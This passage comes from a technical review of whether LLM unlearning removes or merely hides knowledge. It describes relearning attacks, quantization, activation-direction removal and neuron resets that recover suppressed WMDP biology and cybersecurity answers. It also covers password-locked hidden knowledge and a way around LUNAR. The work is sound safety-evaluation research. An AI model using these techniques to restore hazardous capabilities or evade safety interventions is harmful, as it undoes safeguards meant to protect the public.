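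The 88% recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out group divided by the original model's, after both have had the same further training. It doesn't correct for guessing, which would score about 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70% on such questions, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would still mean that the unlearned model had regained about 81% of the original's accuracy above chance.

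### Objections to the 88% figure

The further training might have taught the model something about the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger checked this on Random Birthdays by giving the same training to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above chance. They could not run this check for the facts that Llama learned in its original training, because there is no reference model that never saw them. But the date of Pac-Man's release gives almost no information about when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so leakage is unlikely to explain much of the recovery.

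They also tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes over the data, and reported the best result. Picking the best of 36 scores on the same questions makes every model's result slightly too high, which may be why the model with no knowledge of the birthdays reached 31.2%.

The Random Birthdays result is a more serious complication. In an earlier version of the study, further training recovered these facts, but a reviewer's question about duplicate names revealed that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After this error was fixed, the birthdays were hard to recover from models unlearned with gradient difference or overwriting. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate under 35% would leave these models close to the 31.2% scored by the model that never saw them, so the two methods may have actually removed the birthdays.

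Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from a brief final round of training are shallow and easy to undo. Another possibility is that the model memorizes random facts in isolation, so that recovering some of them doesn't help recover the others. Their second experiment counts at least partly against this. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the network's layers and then changed only the second half to hide them, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after training on some of them. Under either explanation, TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned earlier, because it also teaches its facts in a final round of training.

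If the training facts really are independent of the tested ones, they can't determine the tested answers, so whatever in the weights lets the model restore a right answer is information about that answer. This responds to the objection that the test is too strict because a few facts about Harry Potter might be enough for a model to recover others, even after everything about him had been removed.

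The test can more easily be too lenient than too strict, passing a model that still stores the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on four groups of facts might not recover the fifth. A developer could even train a model to reveal the facts only after a password, and further training without the password might not recover them. The test also requires knowledge that can be divided into independent groups, and nobody can divide the ability to write computer code that way.

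### Recovery from loosely related text

Deeb and Roger's method requires part of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public text about a related subject can be enough to recover the unlearned knowledge. They call this benign relearning.

Their TOFU experiment still used part of the forget set. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors. For each author, they set aside every question that mentioned one chosen book and trained the unlearned model on a sample of the remaining questions. When asked for another famous book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti besides *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model gave the made-up title "Tensor Law". After the further training, it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*, which the new data never mentioned. With light unlearning, the model recovered more than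 70% of the missing titles. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

They then tested relearning from public information. A Llama 2 model had memorized an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearned it. Training it on general facts GPT-4 had written about Harry, Ron and Hermione brought its continuations of the excerpt much closer to the real text. For WMDP, they trained the unlearned model on general paragraphs based on public articles and had GPT-4 score its answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning with NPO and 5.08 after the further training.

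The WMDP figures are weaker evidence than the book titles. The scores reflect how relevant and useful an answer looks, and the unlearned models often wrote broken text, so a return to fluent writing would raise the scores even if the models recovered no forgotten facts. There was no reference model to show how large this effect was. The result also depended on the measure. After RMU, the models easily regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get them to complete sentences correctly.

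A smaller experiment suggests how the recovery works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of English first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists only as far as "Anthony". When the original data contained the pair seven times, the model wrote "Mark" next in 100% of tests, compared with 23% for three repetitions and 0% for one. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the link between them intact, so the model could recover "Mark" after relearning only "Anthony".

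They also varied the new training text. Gibberish brought the pair back in 9% of tests and English women's names in 20%. English text ending in "Anthony" brought it back every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so including the right name was evidently not enough.

### Shared form or shared topic

A later benchmark, BLUR, concluded that recovery depends on how closely the new text matches the forgotten topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran its experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and found two flaws. The sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so one pass over each gave the model different amounts of training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the end could miss the peak. Once they gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the best score, most of the advantage of related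 text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler produced about as much recovery as passages about Harry.

They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and measured it by edit distance:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)} ,$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a text. Turning "Lima" into "Lisbon" takes four changes, so their similarity is $1 - 4/6 \approx 0.33$.

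Their main experiment used TOFU questions that ask for a forgotten author's full name, such as the one born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One of two new training sets contained other questions about the same forgotten authors. The other contained questions asking for the full names of authors in the retain set, so it shared the wording but none of the people. Its average similarity to the tested questions was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the set about the forgotten authors.

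The questions with the same wording brought back more names than the questions about the same authors after gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with the same wording recovered names within a few steps, while those about the same authors recovered nothing. The questions about the same authors did worse even though they had the advantage of containing the forgotten authors' names and sometimes their birthplaces.

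Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. As unlearning went on, the model's average loss grew faster on the template than on the name. Unlearning had mostly made the model unable to begin the sentence, and training on other authors' names restored that ability.

The unlearned models must have kept the recovered names in their weights rather than getting them from the wording. When Yoon and colleagues gave a reference model the same further training, it produced none of the names at any of the five points they checked, with either training set. The reanalysis does change what a researcher can conclude when further training fails to recover the names. Someone who tried only questions about the same authors would have wrongly concluded that 50 steps of gradient ascent had removed them.

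Deeb and Roger's test recovers so much partly because its training facts and tested facts share a multiple-choice format. A researcher looking for hidden knowledge should train on new data that matches the format of the test question as closely as possible.

Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't succeed by suppressing one template. In their test, this reduced the similarity from 0.45 to 0.22, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names came back. It also did less harm to the retain set. Their experiment doesn't show whether the names are gone or whether there is no longer one template whose repair would bring them back.

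### Training on unrelated data

With some unlearning methods, neither the topic nor the form of the relearning data seems to matter much. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. It scored 64.4% before unlearning, 29.9% after RMU and 29.5% after NPO. They then trained each unlearned model on just ten texts from the retain set, which contains general biology and excludes the hazardous material. The RMU model's score rose to 61.6% and the NPO model's to 52.7%, with almost no change in general ability.

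For RMU, that is a gain of about 400 correct answers out of 1,273. Ten passages of ordinary biology can't have taught the model those answers. Training on five texts from the forget set raised accuracy about as much for RMU, to 62.4%, but less for NPO, to 47.4%. The further training evidently switched off a suppressing mechanism, and the content of the texts mattered less.

A study posted on an online forum in 2026 used training data further from the unlearned subject. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to train six published versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. In the table, ILU marks variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP is a form of refusal training.

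| Method | WMDP before | WMDP after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

After training on arithmetic, the RMU model regained nearly everything it had lost. The gradient difference model also improved a lot, but its MMLU score rose even more, starting from chance level. It had been unable to answer questions on any subject, and the training restored its general ability to answer them.

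*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports another model whose apparent recovery was partly a repair of this kind. Damage can also prevent relearning from recovering knowledge that a model still stores. Three badly damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the same study regained at most 1.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence about what they had stored. A researcher should therefore measure general ability before and after the training, and distrust any recovery that comes with a rise in general ability.

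### Recovered letters and recovered knowledge

A WMDP score depends only on the probabilities a model gives to four answer letters, so a model can score well without being able to explain any of its answers. To check for this, the forum study also examined the models' written replies, mainly after a different intervention, in which the author removed one direction from the model's activations while it ran. Removing that direction raised the RMU model's WMDP score from 28.0% to 53.9% and the ILU-RMU model's from 34.3% to 57.9%.

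The author then had both models write replies to questions where their choice had changed. Only 40% of the RMU replies and 47% of the ILU-RMU replies gave reasoning that supported the correct answer. Another 23% of the RMU replies and 10% of the ILU-RMU replies gave the right letter without supporting it, and the rest were incoherent or self-contradictory. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, though the rater knew which replies were which.

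Even on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of replies gave sound reasoning. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage that the models already had, so the percentages above don't mean that more than half the recovery was luck. Still, a rise in multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. This also applies to the multiple-choice results of Deeb and Roger and of Łucki and colleagues.

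The forum study also tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer. Refusal in language models often depends on a single direction in the activations, and removing it stops them from refusing. A clean refusal direction could be isolated only in the ILU-RMU model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but WMDP accuracy didn't improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. The mathematics training had raised the same model's score by almost 24 points. The ordinary refusal mechanism therefore wasn't suppressing the model's biology answers.

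### Rounding the weights

Quantization recovers forgotten facts without any new training data. It stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which means rounding it to one of a small number of values. *QUAIL* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for evenly spaced values. If the smallest weight is $a$ and the largest is $b$, then $N$ bits give steps of width $\Delta = (b - a)/2^N$, and each weight $w$ becomes

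$$a + k\,\Delta ,$$

where $k$ is $(w - a)/\Delta$ rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose weights range from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.30 to 0.31. At 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.008 and they round to different values. If most of the changes from unlearning are this small, the 4-bit version of the unlearned model is nearly the same as the 4-bit version of the original.

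Developers deliberately keep unlearning's changes to the model small to protect performance on the retain set. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that several standard methods fail when the model is quantized. In its leading example, the quantized model retained about 89% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

Quantization is a valid test for stored knowledge because rounding the weights can't teach a model anything. A negative result, in which the fact doesn't reappear, is less informative because unlearning may have changed the weights by more than the rounding step, and a change that large can either suppress a fact or remove it.

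Results can also be mixed for a single method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) says that its method keeps memorization low at 4 bits. Scores on forgotten books did stay the same or fall, but on forgotten news articles the question-answering score rose from about 19 to 29 and the text-reproduction score from about 1 to 6, which looks like partial recovery.

### Methods that resist relearning

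Some newer methods hold up much better. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, present JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions. It differs from ordinary refusal training in its loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions and can't grow without limit. If the model gives the refusal's next token a probability $q$, the size of the push on its output scores is

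$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} .$$

The more common KL loss gives $2(1-q)$. At $q = 0.001$, JensUn's loss gives about 0.007 and the KL loss gives about 2. JensUn therefore makes smaller changes to the model at first, and a developer can run it for longer without ruining the model.

Singh and colleagues applied unlearning to 100 facts about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, in Llama 3.2 3B. They counted a fact as recalled if the model gave it in reply to any of 15 wordings of a question, each tried with and without examples of other answered questions. The original model recalled 76% of the facts. The next table gives the percentage recalled after unlearning, and then after 600 steps of training on general knowledge or on the retain set.

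| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After general knowledge | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL loss | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Prompting the two JensUn models before further training showed no difference between them, and neither did training them on general knowledge. Only training on the retain set showed that the shorter unlearning had left facts behind.

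In a harder test, close to Deeb and Roger's, they trained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two topics and tested it on the other three. It recovered 3 of 60 held-out answers after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Within the Salem topic, training on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 facts recovered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10, respectively. Quantizing the model that had 400 steps of unlearning, to either 8 or 4 bits, recovered nothing.

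Nine of 60 is 15%, about a fifth of the original model's rate. Some of those nine may be guesses, since each question allowed 30 attempts, and testing a reference model would have shown how many. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 26%, so the Salem results alone don't support a strong conclusion.

The bigger doubt is whether the further training was strong enough. Singh and colleagues used one learning rate in their main tests. Deeb and Roger searched extensively over learning rates and training lengths when they tested RepNoise, a method built to resist further training, and they recovered as much accuracy as they got from training the original model. JensUn might resist further training even under such a search, but the published tests don't establish that.

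Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's own test and offer a reason why most methods fail it. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in the rest. They found that unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions and that further training reverses those changes first. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that $T$ steps of training undo in direction $k$ is about

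$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T} ,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If training has undone 95% of the change in one direction, it has undone only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, MCU, therefore aims unlearning at the minor directions. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters shared directions out of each update, and with the MLP Breaking loss, which disrupts the parts of the network thought to hold facts. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after training on the other facts. The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 68.4% on Years.

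| Method | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Combining CIR with MCU keeps accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowers the MMLU score by less than two points. This is the best published result on this test among the methods discussed here, and it applies to facts from the original training, which Deeb and Roger found hardest to remove. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU made little difference without it.

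Xiao and colleagues did not try quantization or adversarial prompts. Their theory also suggests that a model could pass the test while still holding the facts, because a change in directions that further training barely touches would survive whether it had destroyed the facts or only blocked them. The results rule out the easy kind of suppression that affects older methods, but don't by themselves prove that the facts were removed. A model trained on filtered data from the start would be a useful baseline.

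### Relearning compared with a false premise

Researchers have used relearning to find suppressed facts, but nobody has measured how well false premises reveal them. The table compares the two as probes.

| | Relearning | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights, or a service that lets customers train the model | Ordinary prompts, or output probabilities for calculating $D$ |
| Cost | Several training runs for each model | A few prompts for each fact |
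| Sensitivity | High for older methods, much lower for JensUn and CIR | Not measured on unlearned models |
| Main causes of false alarms | Answers in the new data, repair of general damage, choosing the best of many runs | Guesses, hints in the premise, a habit of contradicting the user |

Relearning takes much more compute than testing with false premises. Deeb and Roger's procedure needs 12 training runs for one unlearned model, one for each combination of six learning rates and two choices of held-out group, and another 12 for the comparison model. A researcher could test every fact in the forget set with a false premise using less compute than one of those runs. An outsider who can chat with a model but can't train it can use only the false-premise test.

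Relearning and false premises also test different things. Relearning tests a whole group of facts at once and changes the model in the process, so it shows what someone with access to the weights could extract. A false premise tests one fact in the model that people use. If a model fails to correct the premise about Lima but names Lisbon after training on ten unrelated texts, the two results don't conflict, because the fact was in the weights but the prompt failed to bring it out.

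Relearning tests and counterfactual probes mostly give false alarms for different reasons, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence of stored knowledge than either result alone. Guessing, however, can cause false alarms in both.

Relearning might also make false-premise tests more sensitive. A researcher could train both models to correct false birthplaces of authors in the retain set, then tell them that Quintela was born in Lima. The training would teach the form of a correction without mentioning her, and shared form brought back the names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. If the unlearned model then named Lisbon more often than the reference model did, the extra corrections would be evidence of residual knowledge. No published study appears to have tried this.

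## Evidence from inside the network

Further training can show that an unlearned model still held a fact, but not why the model didn't state it. A researcher with access to the weights can look for the cause by tracing the computation from question to answer. Whether a false premise about Marta Quintela could get the model to answer "Lisbon" depends on what triggers the suppression and where in the network it acts.

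### What researchers can read inside a model

The probability the model gives each possible answer is the easiest thing to read. On a multiple-choice test, a model normally picks a letter. An answer-ranking test drops the letters and compares the probabilities of the written-out answers. Suppose an unlearned model is asked for Quintela's birthplace and gives 26% to the letter for Porto and 24% to the letter for Lisbon, the correct answer. On the answer-ranking test, it might give 0.4% to "Lisbon" and 0.1% to "Porto". It would almost never write either city, but it still ranks the correct one higher. That could reflect stored knowledge or a guess from her surname, so the reference model needs the same test.

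A layer readout shows how an answer develops. Each layer of the network adds to a running list of numbers, and after the last layer a matrix $W$ turns the list into a score for every token. The readout applies that final step early. With $h_\ell$ for the numbers after layer $\ell$, it calculates

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big) ,$$

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" converts scores into probabilities. The result estimates what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The table gives invented probabilities of "Lisbon" in a model with 32 layers.

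| Model | After layer 12 | After layer 24 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Unlearned, answer blocked late | 5% | 55% | 1% |
| Unlearned, computation disrupted early | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Reference model | 1% | 4% | 12% |

The readout reveals the late block but shows no sign of Lisbon in the disrupted model, even though that model's weights may still hold the fact. It may also miss an answer that the middle layers represent in a form the final step can't decode.

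Researchers can also train a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Li and colleagues used on WMDP. The probe learns one direction for each possible answer and picks the answer whose direction best matches the model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a "cat direction". Activations close to this direction are a good sign that the model is processing something about cats, but they reveal very little about how the model works.

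The standard objection to such classifiers is that they may find information the model cannot use. A model's activations for "Marta Quintela" will reflect that the name looks Portuguese. A classifier trained on other authors' birthplaces could learn to match Portuguese names with Lisbon and get Quintela's birthplace right, even though the model never made that connection. Training the same classifier on the reference model would catch this.

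The reference model only partly resolves the objection, because the unlearned model might encode Lisbon in activations that its later layers don't use. That would still be residual knowledge, since someone with the weights could extract it, but it wouldn't help predict the model's replies. To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

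Newer tools raise a similar problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one that trains one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the describing copy came from the model before unlearning, it would still contain Quintela's birthplace and might produce "Lisbon" from its own weights rather than from the activations.

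### Correct answers behind failing scores

In the largest study of this kind on unlearned models, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

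The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. On the usual test with lettered answers, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the written-out answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

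Random ranking would put the correct answer first only a quarter of the time, so luck can't explain a majority across so many questions. Easy questions might explain part of it, because choosing questions that the original model got right favors those with implausible wrong options. A model that never saw the hazardous texts could also solve some of them, but WMDP has no such reference model for measuring how many.

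The result is also the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found in their test on famous people, where NPO lowered the probability of answers such as "1947" far more than that of the letters.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Shone and Dunlap worked with individual neurons, the small units in each layer. A neuron computes one number, its activation $a_i$, from the output of earlier layers. It then adds $a_i w_i$ to the running list, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector, so a researcher can reset one neuron and leave the rest of the network alone. In several of the unlearned models, returning just a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

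Those few dozen neurons, roughly 0.01% of the total, came from the model that had the knowledge, so they might have restored some of it. They are unlikely to have restored much, judging by experiments in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). In those experiments, researchers switched off neurons in ordinary models until the models got a fact wrong. 凤凰网 reports that this took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts.

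These experiments also show roughly what happens when a model loses a fact. After the researchers intervened on neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced García Márquez with Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model that had lost Quintela's birthplace would similarly name some plausible city. But in 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the top-ranked answer to most questions was still correct.

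### A disruption triggered by the topic

The study found two main ways that unlearning hides answers. In one, text about cybersecurity scrambles the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test seem to work this way.

RMU is an obvious candidate for this mechanism because it left Peng and colleagues' model unable to repeat even a name in its prompt.

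In models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one consistent direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction, the same for every question, can't contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must have kept most of those answers.

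If this is the same CUT that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, the result also weakens their linear-probe evidence that the knowledge was removed. Those probes scored only slightly above chance, but the disruption may have scrambled the activations the probes used while leaving the knowledge in the weights. This would fit the invented readout above, in which an early disruption looks just like missing knowledge. The two studies used different tests and probably different models, so the comparison is loose.

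However, a consistent shift does not by itself show that the answers are still stored. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on any narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that researchers can identify the subject from those biases. The shift in an unlearned model may therefore show only that its developer targeted cybersecurity. The evidence that the answers survive is that they return when the shift is gone.

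### A block near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (which is designed to withstand further training) hide answers differently. According to 凤凰网, the correct answer seems to emerge partway through the model's layers and is then suppressed just before the output. The suppression comes from neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times stronger, and up to several hundred times stronger with TAR.

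This may explain why the rankings survived. A strong push that is the same for every question would lower the scores of many answers at once. If it lowers "Lisbon" and "Porto" by the same amount, neither will appear in a reply, but "Lisbon" will still rank above "Porto". The measure $D$ would survive for the same reason.

Experiments on a model that had not undergone unlearning show how to tell such mechanisms apart. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied why a model picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context. The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true, found the right answer only for a later step to replace it, or been kept from finding the right answer at all. The evidence favored the last explanation. A feature linked to refusal was interfering with the components that normally locate the correct option, and turning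 that feature down restored accuracy to 93%.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't make removal easy, because unrelated facts share neurons. Shone and Dunlap found one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that supplies "John" both in the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and as the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove the first fact would affect the second. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning methods in general, which change parameters that the model also needs for other purposes. Alternatively, it describes how developers can confine a capability to chosen parameters from the start and later delete those parameters, but this requires training a new model.

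It is uncertain how well neuron-level findings will hold in much larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest needed about twenty times as many in total. A fix that involves a few dozen neurons in one model might involve far more in a larger one.

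### Redirecting answers at one layer

The LUNAR method deliberately creates a block by retraining a single matrix in one layer, so that questions about the forget set produce activations that normally lead to "I don't know". The replies are fluent, and early tests suggested that the method resisted attacks by people with access to the weights.

A re-examination posted online in July 2026 found two ways around it. One was to train the model further with a reward for replies that overlapped with the forgotten answers. This recovered many of the answers, mostly by changing earlier layers rather than the retrained matrix. But the reward depended on the true answers, so the training could have taught the model some of them and doesn't meet the condition for a valid relearning test.

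The other way was to compare activations on questions the model refused with those on questions it answered. The difference showed which layer LUNAR had changed and in what direction. Shifting the activations back along that direction recovered a large part of the forgotten answers, without access to the original model. One direction is again too little to hold all those answers, so this is the better evidence that LUNAR left them in the weights. However, the facts came from invented legal contracts, and knowledge learned from the web might be harder to recover this way.

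The direction that worked came from LUNAR's own refusals. Removing an ordinary refusal direction had not helped in the earlier tests on WMDP biology, so a researcher has to find the direction that the particular unlearning method created.

### Reading stored knowledge directly from the weights

With all these tools, researchers infer what a language model stores from how it behaves when something changes. In a very small network, they can directly inspect what it stores. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues did this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), using two-layer networks that learn logical formulas.

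A formula consists of several clauses, each a short list of variables that must all be true, and the network should output "yes" if any clause holds. Some neurons in the first layer detect a particular clause by developing large weights on its variables, while others suppress false positives. Each clause stands in for a fact, and one can tell from the weights whether the network has stored it.

The researchers erased a clause in three ways, using gradient ascent, a task-vector method and distillation. They chose settings so that the network no longer recognized that clause but still recognized the other clauses. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only data that doesn't involve the clause.

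They then compared the clause's weights before and after, using cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. They also trained the erased networks further for up to 60 passes over the data, and counted the clause as recovered once a network detected it 80% of the time. The table gives the distance for the clause-detecting neurons, the share of networks that recovered, and the median number of passes recovery took.

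| Method | Distance | Training on the erased clause | Training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 100%, 7 passes | 46%, 37 passes |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 100%, 10 passes | 83%, 14 passes |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 100%, 17 passes | 0% |

After gradient ascent, the networks no longer recognized the clause, although the pattern of weights that encoded it had barely changed. Many recovered it from data about other clauses, much as Łucki and colleagues' models recovered hazardous knowledge from ordinary biology texts.

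The distance of about 1 after distillation does not by itself show that the clause was removed, because a second network might store the same clause in different neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would then show no match. Better evidence is that none of the distilled networks recovered the clause from the other clauses. They also failed to recover it within 60 passes when the new data covered every clause, including the erased one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled network was organized around the remaining clauses and could not easily store another. The failure to relearn may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to add a fact to a network.

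The researchers also asked whether training on other clauses recovers the erased one by random drift or by reversing the erasure. In every comparison, the share of the weight change that lay along the line of the original erasure was between 0.91 and 1.00. A random change would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. They conclude that the training reverses the erasure.

That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly beyond what the measure shows. The share has no sign, so a change that continued the erasure would score as high as one that undid it. The scores were also just as high for clauses that had not been erased. Cosine distance also ignores size, so a value near 0 suggests that erasure mostly scaled a clause's weights up or down together. Any later training that rescaled them would automatically move them along the same line.

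Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work. In a language model, nobody knows which weights encode Quintela's birthplace, and the fact is probably spread over many neurons that also encode other facts. The small-network results prove that a network can score zero on a forgotten item while its storage of that item is nearly unchanged, but they can't show how often this happens in language models.

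### What each mechanism predicts for false premises

Nobody appears to have tested false premises on models whose suppression mechanism is known. The two mechanisms would probably produce different results, and the table lists predictions for a model that still stores Lisbon.

| Test | Disruption triggered by the topic | Late block on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Quintela was born in Lima. Where was she born?" | Same failure as the plain question | Lisbon may appear in a correction |
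| A harmless sentence about Quintela, then the question | Same failure | Little change, if the form of the reply stays the same |
| Layer readout on either prompt | No sign of Lisbon | Lisbon rises in the middle layers |

If the topic triggers a disruption, the disruption should occur whenever a prompt names Quintela. A premise that contradicts her biography still names her, so it should not prevent the disruption. Peng and colleagues' RMU model fits this prediction, since it almost never answered correctly even when the prompt contained the true answer beside false ones. However, Hindi filler restored many answers in the ELM model that Jang and colleagues tested, perhaps because it kept the model from detecting the topic that triggers the disruption.

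A false premise might more easily reveal knowledge that remains after gradient ascent or NPO, because these methods train against a particular answer to a particular question. The model learns to avoid "Lisbon" after "Where was Marta Quintela born?". After a false premise, the expected reply starts with "Lima" or "No", and "Lisbon" would come later, in a sentence unlike those in the unlearning data, so the model might not suppress it there.

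One finding from the neuron study counts against this prediction. If the block comes from neurons that are active on all text, it may not depend on the form of the question, and a false premise would then work no better as a probe than a plain question. The evidence from Peng and colleagues' NPO model is mixed, because supplying the answer in the prompt usually overcame the block, but not always.

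Even if the block failed, the model might accept Lima, as ordinary models do with facts they know. A layer readout taken during the reply could show whether this had happened. If "Lisbon" rose in the middle layers of the unlearned model but not in those of the reference model, while both replied "Lima", the unlearned model would have kept the fact and adopted the premise anyway. The readout would then have found residual knowledge that the false premise failed to draw out in the reply.

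## Evaluations that could show removal

Each of these probes can miss knowledge that a model still stores, and some can supply the knowledge they are meant to find. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests therefore can't settle whether unlearning worked. It proposes that an evaluation should put as little new information as possible into the model (minimal information injection) and test the model in the ways people will use it (downstream task awareness).

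### Tests that supply the answer

Further training can teach a model things about a forget set it has never seen. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and used up to 500 of them to train Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. Its accuracy then rose on the remaining questions, which the researchers say concern different people. Some of the gain may have come from practice with lettered answers. Either way, the gain looked like the recovery of knowledge that the model had never had.

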